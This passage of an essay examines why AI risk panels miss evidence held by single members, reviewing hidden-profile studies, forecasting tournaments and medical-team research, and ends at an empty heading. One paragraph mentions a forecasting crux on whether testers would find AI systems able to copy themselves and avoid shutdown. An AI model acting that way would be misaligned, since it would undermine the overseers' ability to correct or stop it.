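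Hearing a fact from several people adds evidence if they checked it separately, but not if they all read it in the same briefing pack. In the five-expert example, suppose the panel pools all five private items but hears the published results so often that it counts them twice. The private items still give 32 to 1 in favour, but the published results now give 256 to 1 against. The combined odds are 1 to 8, which puts the panel back at 11%.

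A panel can guard against this by writing each item down once, next to its source, and by asking anyone who confirms an item whether they observed it themselves or read the same source. For unshared evidence, the organisers could have another member check it, for instance by looking at the test logs.

Changing who makes the decision may also help. According to the National Communication Association, the researcher Lyn Van Swol has found that in unstructured groups, members who hold shared information seem more competent and have more influence. When one person decides and the others advise, the reverse is true, and the decision-maker prefers advisers who know something different. A risk panel could copy this by having the experts advise one person who writes the estimate, although the result would depend heavily on that person's judgement.

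### Hearing what the others think

The psychologist Andreas Mojzisch says that 90% of groups open a discussion by saying which option they favour, in an interview for Jarrett (2010), *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2010) reports four experiments on the effects of doing so.

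In the first three experiments, people worked alone on a hidden profile about job candidates. The researchers gave some of them invented reports of which candidate the other group members preferred. Everybody then received all the information that the others supposedly had. Those who saw the reports were less likely to find the best candidate, and a memory test suggested that they had paid less attention to the new information. The first two experiments ruled out the explanations that people were defending their own position or that the reports simply gave them more to read. The third showed that the harm persisted even when one of the other members supposedly favoured the best candidate.

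The fourth experiment used real discussions, with 180 students in 60 groups of three. Groups that began by exchanging preferences did worse there too.

A related experiment, reported in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation* (Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011), gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In it, 120 students came to the laboratory in groups of four, expecting to discuss two applicants for a job at a travel agency. Each student read a fact sheet and chose an applicant. The experimenter then told some students that two of the other three agreed with them, told others that all three disagreed, and told the rest nothing. Finally, all the students read three more sheets, supposedly from the other members, which showed that the applicant they had rejected was the better one.

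| What the student heard about the others | Switched to the better applicant |
|---|---|
| Two of the three agree with you | 22% |
| All three disagree with you | 56% |
| Nothing | 53% |

Thinking they were in the majority led students to make worse final choices. They gave less credit to new facts that contradicted their choice than students who thought they were alone, which partly accounts for the difference between the two groups. Hearing that everybody disagreed was not clearly better than hearing nothing. Some students who heard this may also have been following the crowd, which happened to be right in this experiment.

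Rothmund and colleagues also found no reliable tendency overall for students to mark down unshared facts that contradicted their opinion, though this bias varied with the circumstances. For example, when students knew nothing about the others' views, the bias was smaller if the researchers had told them that one applicant was demonstrably better. Telling them this made no difference to the bias once they knew the others' views. It also did not improve their final choices in any condition, though the manipulation was fairly weak.

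In the five-expert example, each expert privately arrives at 11%. If the organiser opens the meeting by showing the five matching estimates, the experts learn that they all agree just before they hear the evidence that should change their minds. An organiser can avoid this by collecting estimates without showing them to anyone until the panel has gone through the evidence. A facilitator should also avoid opening with "Where does everyone stand?", which is probably one of the worst ways to begin, though a natural one.

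### Forgetting and getting it wrong

Researchers usually collect the fact sheets before the discussion starts, so groups have to work from memory. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, asked how much of the failure this caused. They repeated the 1985 student-politics experiment with money at stake. Participants saw ratings instead of descriptions, such as "positive" for work experience or "negative" for public service. Everyone in a group of four earned a dollar for each positive rating of the candidate they chose and lost 50 cents for each negative one. This removed any disagreement about what counted in a candidate's favour.

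When participants could take their sheets into the discussion, all 12 groups chose the best candidate. When they had to hand the sheets in first, only 2 of 18 did, which is worse than guessing. Participants remembered about a third of what they had read. Lightle and colleagues applied the same sampling formula to recall instead of mentioning, and calculated that participants would have needed to remember 58% for the group to have an even chance.

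A second experiment cut the number of ratings for each candidate from 16 to seven. Participants remembered 85% of them correctly. If groups had shared everything they remembered, 78% should have succeeded, but only 35% did (14 of 40). Reluctance to share doesn't seem to have been the cause. The groups filled in most of the checklist they had been given, and 93% of them chose a candidate with the highest score on it.

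The problem was that participants misremembered 13% of the ratings, so some of the entries were wrong. If one participant misremembered a shared rating, the other three could correct the mistake, and the groups corrected 88% of these. Nobody could correct a mistake about a private rating. Since the shared ratings favoured the wrong candidate and the private ones favoured the right one, the corrections helped the wrong candidate. Lightle and colleagues estimate that 67% of groups would have succeeded if they could have corrected private mistakes as often as shared ones. They also found that people were more likely to forget bad ratings of their own favourite, but this accounted for at most five or six percentage points of the shortfall.

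Groups may therefore talk so much about shared facts because they are sorting out whose memory is right, which is a more charitable explanation. Lightle and colleagues go further and argue that groups' poor performance has little to do with how they share or process information. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because their participants were given a price for each rating and never had to judge how much a fact mattered. The students choosing a professor did have to make that judgment, and three-quarters of those who had named a favourite after reading one list made the wrong final choice, even with every fact in front of them.

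Even on a panel whose members bring notes, an expert who quotes an unpublished result from memory can easily get the success rate wrong, or forget that the model had extra tools, and no one else will know. Panels should ask for the document, or at least have each member write down her private evidence and check the figures before the meeting. Lightle and colleagues also recommend duplicating some effort, so that a second person knows enough to catch a mistake. This also gives the item two chances to come up.

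### Is talking about shared evidence the main problem?

The popular explanation of these experiments is that groups fail because they spend their time on what everybody already knows. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, tested this by comparing three levels of performance on a hidden profile: what members chose before discussion, what real groups chose, and what groups would choose if only the limits of individual thinking held them back.

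The real groups did better than their members had done before the discussion, but worse than groups free of the usual problems of discussion, and even those groups did not always find the right answer. Exchanging too little information overall, rather than favouring shared information, appeared to hold the real groups back. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt describe these data as preliminary, but the data fit Winquist and Larson's finding that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected the quality of decisions.

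The sampling formula shows why the two problems are easy to confuse. When *p* is 0.3, a fact that all five members know is 2.8 times as likely to come up as a fact that only one member knows. When *p* is 0.8, it is only 1.25 times as likely. A group therefore looks more biased the less its members exchange. If a facilitator discouraged talk about the published results until they, too, came up in only 30% of meetings, the discussion would be balanced, but the panel would know no more about the private items than before.

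Sharing more information does not always lead to better decisions, however. Faulmüller and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment in which requiring members to act as advocates got groups to exchange more information but did not improve their decisions on hidden profiles. In another, from 2007, groups did not favour shared facts that fitted their opinions over unshared facts that contradicted them, yet most members still failed to take the contrary facts into account. The language models in HiddenBench, by contrast, solved over 90% of the tasks once every fact was in the conversation. A protocol that gets models to share their evidence may therefore fix most of the problems in a group of models, but people can still keep their first answer after seeing all the evidence.

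In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) ask how much information people deal with and how one-sidedly they deal with it, both in the discussion and in the thinking that goes with it. On a risk panel, the amount of information is fairly easy to monitor during the discussion. A facilitator can keep a running list of separate pieces of evidence that only one member had and see whether it is still growing, which is more informative than timing how long the panel spends on the published results. It is harder to tell whether members have given those items the weight they deserve. One check is to ask each member for a likelihood ratio for each item, then compare her final estimate with the one her ratios imply.

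## Dissent and unshared evidence are different things

Panel members who disagree with the majority may have the same evidence as everyone else and weigh it differently. A member with evidence that nobody else has may agree with the majority, so looking only among dissenters can miss it.

The experts in the SaferAI pilot saw the same benchmark tasks but disagreed about what the results meant for real malware work, and a panel can't settle that kind of dispute by pooling facts.

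Suppose one of the five experts in the worked example thinks the published test results count only 4 to 1 against the dangerous capability, while the others think they count 16 to 1 against it. Her private item counts 2 to 1 in favour, so her odds are 1 to 2 and she says 33%, while her colleagues say 11%. She has no more private evidence than anyone else. If the organisers print her estimate in a minority report, readers learn that one expert gives the published tests less weight, but nothing about the five private items.

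In the original version of the example, all five experts say 11%. Secret ballots, anonymous comments and minority reports help people who disagree, and here nobody does. A panel could therefore follow every rule for protecting minority opinion and still lose all the evidence that only a minority of its members hold.

If members list their evidence with a likelihood ratio for each item, the organiser can also see why two members disagree. If one list contains items that the other lacks, the members have different evidence. If the lists match but the ratios differ, they read the same evidence differently. If the ratios match too, the members must have started from different prior odds, or someone made an arithmetic mistake. This only works for evidence that people can put into words, so it might miss the biologist's laboratory skill.

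### What disagreement does to a discussion

Dissent could still help indirectly if arguing makes people share what they know. It didn't help Stasser and Titus's "conflict" groups, but the students in them often didn't form the preferences their fact sheets were meant to produce. By a later calculation, at most about a quarter of the groups had the planned pattern of opinions.

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, studied the opinions that members actually held. Groups of three chose among three candidates for a professorship. None of the groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate chose the best one. The success rate was 5% in groups that split two against one, and 50% in groups where each member preferred a different candidate. But in those groups one member must have favoured the best candidate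 from the start, which may explain the higher success rate.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, got round this by adding a fourth candidate. Students acted as an airline's selection committee hiring a pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, while A, B and D each had four good and six bad. Each student read only six of the ten points about each candidate. C looked worst, with three good points and three bad, while the others each appeared to have four good and two bad.

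The students studied their sheets, privately chose a candidate and handed the sheets back. The researchers then put them into groups of three, using the private choices to decide which groups would start in disagreement. The facts were divided in the same way whether or not the members agreed. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, points out that the students' preferences therefore differed because they valued the candidates' qualities differently, not because some sheets favoured A and others B.

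| Private choices before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favour the same weaker candidate | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagree, and nobody favours the best candidate | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagree, and one favours the best candidate | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Everyone has all the facts | 100% (19 of 19) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, but the difference between the first two rows is only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and about three-quarters of the groups in the second row still failed. Groups with three different opinions did no better than groups with one dissenter (43% and 44% succeeded).

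The third row is less encouraging for a real panel than it looks, because the students who favoured C had no better information than the rest, and an organiser can't tell in advance which dissenter will be right.

The groups that disagreed talked for longer, 26 minutes on average compared with 15 for the unanimous groups. One unanimous group compared preferences, found that they matched and finished without mentioning any facts. Groups with dissent mentioned about 59% of their unshared facts, compared with 42% for unanimous groups. But they also mentioned more of the shared facts, about 82% compared with 67%, so the balance between the two kinds hardly changed. The benefit seems to have come mostly from mentioning more facts of both kinds.

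If the five experts mentioned their private items at these rates, a unanimous panel would hear roughly two of the five items and a divided panel roughly three. By the earlier arithmetic, the unanimous panel would answer 20% and the divided one 33%, when the full evidence supports 67%. All five items would come up in about one meeting in 77 if the panel agreed and one in 14 if it did not. Disagreement therefore helps, but even a divided panel would usually miss some of the evidence.

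Schulz-Hardt and colleagues recommend putting people with different opinions on important committees, but warn that real dissent can make meetings longer and groups less cohesive. They also acknowledge that organisers need to know candidates' opinions beforehand. This is feasible for a risk panel because many experts have published their views. Choosing people with different opinions wouldn't help if, as in the five-expert example, everyone available has read the same results and drawn the same conclusion.

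### When each member argues for her own side

Klocke studied disagreement that did come from different evidence. He gave 30 groups of three people who already knew one another a modified version of the pilot task. In half the groups, each member's sheet favoured a different weaker candidate, while in the other half all three sheets favoured the same weaker candidate.

Some groups also trained beforehand by assembling a jigsaw puzzle designed to show either the value of pieces that only one person has or the danger of clinging to a first solution. The experimenter then explained how the same mistake happens in group decisions.

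57% of the groups chose the best candidate. Both kinds of training led groups to mention more facts, but neither improved their decisions. Dissent improved decisions only among the untrained groups, but only five of those had dissent and five did not, and the difference fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

Members of divided groups were more one-sided in what they said, bringing up points that favoured their own candidate, but less one-sided in how they evaluated and remembered the facts. Klocke's explanation is that when three people each push a different candidate, each hears the case against their own choice from the others. The quality of a group's decision correlated with how its members evaluated the evidence, not with how many facts they mentioned. This conflicts with the 2006 result, though Klocke warns that his sample was too small to rule out an effect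 of discussion.

This arrangement fails in the five-expert example, where each expert's private item counts against her own conclusion. If the experts mention only points that support their conclusions, all five will talk about the published results and nobody will make the opposite case.

A facilitator could ask each member, "What do you know that counts against your own estimate?" If everyone in the example answered fully, all five private items would come out without anyone having to dissent. None of these experiments tested that question on people, but language models did well under the Exchange-then-Decide protocol, which includes a similar request for a reason why the current favourite might be wrong.

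### Appointing a devil's advocate

If a panel has no dissenters, the organisers can ask somebody to play devil's advocate and argue against the majority, whatever she privately believes. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with real disagreement, and Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that appeared to come from other people but were written by the researchers. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the compensation should be low. In some conditions, a third argued for a high figure, and his arguments were the same whether he was said to believe them or to have been asked by the experimenter to play devil's advocate.

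The participants then listed their thoughts, and a devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt them to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by varying what people knew about the advocate's real opinion. In one version the advocate believed the assigned position, in another the advocate did not, and in a third nobody knew. Real dissenters led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of advocate.

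Experienced professionals responded similarly. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three and recorded what further information each group looked for. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour. A member who really disagreed did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did. Confidence was part of the reason, since groups that are sure of their choice see less need to check it.

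None of these comparisons measured whether anyone disclosed unshared evidence. Greitemeyer and colleagues tested that in the 2006 advocacy experiment, using 28 groups of three that each made four decisions. Half the groups discussed the options freely. In the other half, each member spent three minutes arguing for each of the three options in turn, whatever she preferred, before the group talked freely and decided.

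The groups with assigned advocates mentioned 44% of their unshared facts, compared with 38% in free discussion, and the gap grew with practice, but their decisions were no better. Across both conditions, groups found the best option in just 7% of the hidden profiles, and only when at least one member had favoured it at the start. When most or all members initially favoured the same option, the group chose it 91% of the time. With 14 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but there is little sign that assigned advocates solve the problem.

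Earlier studies found that devil's advocates and similar techniques improve group decisions. Greitemeyer and colleagues note that every member of the groups in those studies typically received the same information, so the groups had nothing to pool. A devil's advocate may therefore help a panel reconsider evidence it already has. She could argue that the published tests gave the model too few attempts, for example, but she couldn't cite an unpublished run she had never heard of.

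### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most thorough attempts to get people to argue out their differences on AI risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The 169 participants were either experts in these fields or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-run questions. In a four-stage process, they made individual forecasts and then refined them in teams. They also wrote detailed rationales, and the organisers gave prizes for good ones.

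The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about the long-run threat from AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. Three of the AI questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the fourth was about when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

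| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. A year after the gold-level result, several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad, according to *Hurtling through 2026*. Later forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in its survey were mostly about right, although the median for the hacking benchmark Cybench was 20 percentage points too low.

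On average, the experts gave the four AI outcomes about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is what one would expect if they knew something about AI that the superforecasters didn't. But the experts may simply have expected their own fields to move quickly. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

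Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no relation to how much long-run risk they saw. If one group had held decisive private evidence, its members might have forecast better. Their similar accuracy is only a weak sign that neither group had such evidence, because someone could know a great deal about how AI systems might escape control and nothing useful about exam scores or the price of hydrogen.

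The tournament also gave participants months to write down their best evidence and a financial incentive to do so. The gap between the two sides most likely persisted because they interpreted much the same evidence differently. The tournament can't prove this, because nobody recorded what each participant knew at the start. Also, a participant bound by a confidentiality agreement could not have shared the evidence it covered, even to win a prize.

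### Looking for a question that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

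Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said something other than the project's arguments had changed their estimates. The organisers had chosen participants because they disagreed strongly, so the participants may have been harder to persuade than most people.

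To explain the remaining gap, unshared evidence would have to move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, or from odds of about 1 to 832 to odds of 1 to 4. That would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 208 to 1, equivalent to nearly eight independent items as strong as the private ones in the five-expert example. It is hard to believe that the concerned participants had that much evidence and failed to get it across in eight weeks, especially as each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The institute does raise the possibility that some of what they knew was hard to articulate.

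The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with many large mammals. Both groups already knew both facts. They disagreed about which was the better guide to AI, and about how far to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. They agreed on much else, including that AI was about 90% likely to outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100.

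The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics who were unmoved by theory said a real demonstration would change their minds. Concerned participants said they would worry less if models kept improving for years without one.

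Nobody had the evidence in that crux in 2023, so it wasn't unshared. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. One difficulty was that the groups were mostly uncertain about different things. The concerned group's best questions tended to be about whether researchers could make AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' were more often about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power.

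Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Treating a colleague's change of mind as evidence can be reasonable, but a panel risks double counting it, just as it does with a repeated fact.

A panel member with an unpublished test for dangerous capabilities has the kind of evidence that these sceptics said would shift their views, and she may well be a sceptic herself. Sharing the result is probably more useful than another hour of argument about the published ones. It may also shift a panel by more than the 5% suggests, because most panels estimate what attackers could do with current or upcoming models, and a test result bears far more directly on that than on whether humanity survives until 2100.

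## Whether the laboratory results apply to AI risk panels

Most of the people in these experiments were students choosing between invented candidates. To conclude that a panel on AI-enabled bioweapons or cyberattacks will also miss what only one member knows, one has to assume six things:

1. Panel members have different evidence about dangerous capabilities.
2. The evidence they all share points towards the wrong answer.
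3. Professionals pool evidence about as badly as students do.
4. Members don't know who knows what.
5. Members want to share what they know.
6. The question has a right answer, which members can recognise once they have the evidence.

Several of these assumptions do not hold for real panels. Experts should do better than strangers in a laboratory if they know one another's work, though promises to keep secrets will make them do worse. Researchers in the field know that the experiments are artificial. Sohrab, Waller and Kaplan (2015) reviewed three decades of them and suggested that variations on Stasser and Titus's design had reached maturity and that it was time to study settings closer to real, changing teams.

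### A result that nobody on the panel had

One case at first seems to show a panel failing to share evidence. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute also asked how that figure would change if AI systems gained particular abilities. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

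Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. TIME adds that study co-author Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, was testing AI systems for this ability without the participants' knowledge.

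But evidence is only unshared if somebody on the panel has it, and Donoughe was one of the researchers, not one of the people they surveyed. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the survey came first and that its findings prompted the comparison with the top team. As far as anyone has reported, then, none of the 68 participants had the decisive result or could have looked it up, so discussion could not have revealed it. Participants could have looked for weaker evidence, for instance by giving a public model some problems from their own laboratories. Perhaps some did. Most of the error, though, was a bad forecast of how fast AI would improve.

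The organisers of a panel could get closer by asking the people who build such tests what they are working on. If one of those people joined the panel, she would have to tell the other members what she knew to have much effect on the result, because the institute reports medians, and one answer among 46 hardly shifts a median, however extreme it is.

Telling the others may not be enough either. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the virology test, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio horizon scan winter 2025 2026*. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about much the same risk, some time after August 2025, the median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. The comparison is loose because the samples differed. The later question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the figure if anything.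 Many of the participants either hadn't heard that AI had passed the test or gave the news much less weight than the first group had said it deserved.

Experts on AI risk hold different evidence, as the Project Glasswing participants did, but a panel's mistake doesn't prove that one of its members knew better.

### When the shared evidence is right

In the laboratory, the shared facts mislead the group because the experimenter chose them to do so, whereas nobody chooses the evidence on AI risk to mislead a panel.

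The five-expert example shows how unusual a hidden profile would be if chance alone dealt out the evidence. Let each private item point either way, still with a strength of 2 to 1. It then favours the claim two times in three if the claim is true, and one time in three if it is false. All five items have to favour the claim before the pooled answer passes 50%. The published results make the claim 1/17 likely, so the chance of this is:

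(1/17) × (2/3)⁵ + (16/17) × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 1.2%

That is about one panel in 86. Mixed evidence is far more common and leads to a much smaller error. Suppose three of the private items favour the claim and two count against it. Three experts would say 11% and two would say 3%, which averages to 8%. Pooling the evidence would give 11%, so the panel would lose little by never meeting.

Discussion usually helps when the shared evidence is sound, as it did for Stasser and Titus's fully informed students. *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* also reports a benefit for clinicians, who made diagnostic estimates and then revised them, either alone or after exchanging information with others in a network. Both groups started at about 76% accuracy. Those who worked alone gained 2.5 percentage points and those in networks gained 5.0, so about half of the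 networks' improvement may have come from thinking again.

A panel can still go wrong by moving its estimate too far in the right direction. In the mixed case above, if repetition leads the experts to count the published results twice, their estimate falls from 11% to 0.8%. They would be right that the model probably lacks the capability, but their risk estimate would be about a fourteenth of what it should be.

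Hidden profiles on AI may also occur more often than by chance, because published results lag behind private ones while models keep improving. Several members with recent private tests may therefore all have found that models are better than the published scores suggest. But if they all tested the same new model, their results are not independent and should not all count in full.

Newer evidence can also be reassuring. The non-profit Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The organisers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

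*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes what the 77 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey predicted before they saw these results.

| Median forecast of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
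| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Anyone at Active Site who saw early data would have had private evidence that AI was less helpful to beginners than most experts thought. The virologists' forecasts are weak evidence against the assumption that a panel most needs specialists' unshared knowledge. A biologist who knows where beginners fail should have predicted a low success rate, but these virologists predicted the highest. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. The evidence is weak because there were only 17 virologists, and the difference between their forecasts and everyone else's was not statistically significant.

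### Three studies of medical teams

The best evidence on whether professionals do any better comes from medicine. Larson and colleagues' 1996 experiment belongs to a set of three with the same basic design. Radcliffe, Lyson and colleagues (2019), in *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making*, list who took part:

| Study | Participants |
|---|---|
| Larson and colleagues, 1996 | 24 residents, 24 first-year interns, 24 medical students |
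| Larson and colleagues, 1998 | 48 interns, 24 third-year medical students |
| Christensen and colleagues, 2000 | 24 residents, 24 first-year interns, 24 medical students |

Dean's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* describes how the 1998 experiment gave team members different facts. Each participant watched a video alone, in which a patient, played by an actor, talked to a doctor. Members of the same team saw slightly different versions.

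The teams in all three studies discussed more of the shared information than of the unshared. In the 1998 study by Larson and colleagues, diagnoses were more accurate when teams pooled more unshared information, but pooling more shared information made no difference. Winquist and Larson had found the same outside medicine. In the 2000 study, teams were less likely to diagnose a case correctly when each member had only part of the information, and more experienced participants were not significantly more accurate.

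However, a third of the participants were still medical students and the rest were doctors in training, so the finding about experience covers only the range from medical school to residency. The participants in the 1996 and 2000 studies also match exactly in number and rank. They may have been the same people, in which case the two studies are not fully independent, although Radcliffe and colleagues say they excluded second analyses of old data. The studies show that medical training doesn't remove the bias, but they can't show whether it weakens the bias, because a medical case and a student election are too different to compare.

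If anything, these teams had an advantage over a risk panel. Doctors discuss cases together every day, in a settled order and with a familiar goal, while the members of a risk panel may be meeting for the first time to answer a question nobody has asked them before. The teams also had leaders, who partly made up for the bias. In the 1996 study, Larson and colleagues found that leaders repeated more case information than anyone else and repeated unshared facts at a steadily increasing rate during the discussion. Leaders in the 1998 study also asked more questions. But repeating facts, whether shared or unshared, only changed which diagnoses the teams leaned toward and did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

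Radcliffe and colleagues conclude from the 1998 study that teams do better when someone tells them to pool their information. That fits the wider finding that groups share more in structured discussions, but the improvement may not carry over to panels that have no agreed way of presenting a case.

### Colleagues and strangers

Students in these experiments usually can't tell which member has the missing facts, but experts on AI risk often have at least a rough idea, because the field is small and many of its members have read each other's papers or worked together.

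People who know each other seem to handle unshared information differently from strangers. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, gave three-person groups a set of clues and asked them to identify the correct suspect. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers did best. When the critical clues were unshared, groups of three acquaintances, or of two acquaintances and a stranger, did best. Strangers tended to add up one another's opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. The strangers' approach was close to the bargaining over numbers that Gigone and Hastie observed, which works well enough if everyone's opinion rests on the same complete evidence.

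In *Collaborative medical decision making*, a 1993 analysis of how doctors confer, Christensen and Larson also treat people's awareness of each other's knowledge as one of two strong influences on what a team discusses, the other being how the information is distributed beforehand.

On this point the laboratory results probably make expert panels look worse than they are, but the advantage of familiarity is limited. The people in Klocke's groups already knew one another, and 43% of the groups still chose the wrong pilot. A panel on biological or cyber risk also has to bring together people from different fields, who are less likely to be acquainted. Even members who know each other's fields may not know each other's latest findings. For example, a virologist may know that SecureBio tests AI systems but not that it has just tested one on the question she is considering. A short note on each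 member's recent work would therefore be more useful than a list of job titles. Some facilitators go further and announce who is the expert on what.

### Reasons to keep quiet

The students in a typical hidden profile experiment gain nothing by hiding a fact, but people outside the laboratory have goals of their own. According to Dean's summary of a 2004 review, Wittenbaum and colleagues pointed out that these goals can conflict with the group's, and that members may withhold information or present it in self-serving ways. An employee of one AI developer may not want a competitor's employee to learn how well an unreleased model performed. An academic may be saving a result for a paper.

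Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, gave three-person groups a hidden profile to solve. Members who were competing with one another withheld more of their unshared information than members who were cooperating, but there was no significant difference for shared information. That makes sense as a strategy, since nobody gains by withholding what everyone already knows. Competing members were also more reluctant to give up their first preference, which helped explain their worse decisions.

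A facilitator at such a meeting would hear members discuss mostly shared evidence, just as if they had forgotten to mention the rest. But the remedies differ, because asking each member in turn helps someone who forgot, while someone who is hiding a fact can answer that she has nothing to add. Organisers can do more by changing members' incentives. Ranking forecasters by accuracy gives them a reason to hold back their best evidence, while prizes for good written rationales, like those in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, give them a reason to disclose it.

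### Evidence that members may not repeat

Some experts would like to share what they know but are not free to. People who work for AI developers have often signed confidentiality agreements. Government scientists may have seen classified test results, which can be a crime to repeat to anyone without clearance. Others have no legal duty to keep quiet but think the information itself is dangerous.

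AI developers can withhold much of what they know even when they choose to disclose a finding. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any affected algorithm, and they have restricted access to the findings. They are also not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when".

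Suppose a panel is estimating how likely it is that criminals will use AI to break widely used encryption within two years, and one member has seen these findings. Her evidence may be the most important that any member has, but she can't disclose it, whether a skilled facilitator or an anonymous questionnaire asks for it. She can let the findings influence her estimate, but then she has to leave her rationale blank or give a reason that isn't the real one. If her estimate is unusual and she gives no reason, others may think she misread the question.

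Developers do publish some findings of this kind. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks in detail. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. A panel is less likely to hear about weaknesses that matter more in practice, so the public evidence will tend to understate the risk. This is another way a hidden profile can arise without anyone designing it.

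In biology, even a general finding can be hazardous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks. Its impact statement calls the finding an "attention hazard", meaning that merely pointing out the possibility could interest people who want to exploit it. The researchers published anyway, arguing that hiding the evidence would hold back safeguards and leave policymakers with an outdated picture of the risk. Another expert could weigh the same considerations and stay silent, and her fellow panellists would not know that she had withheld something.

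#### What organisers can do about secrets

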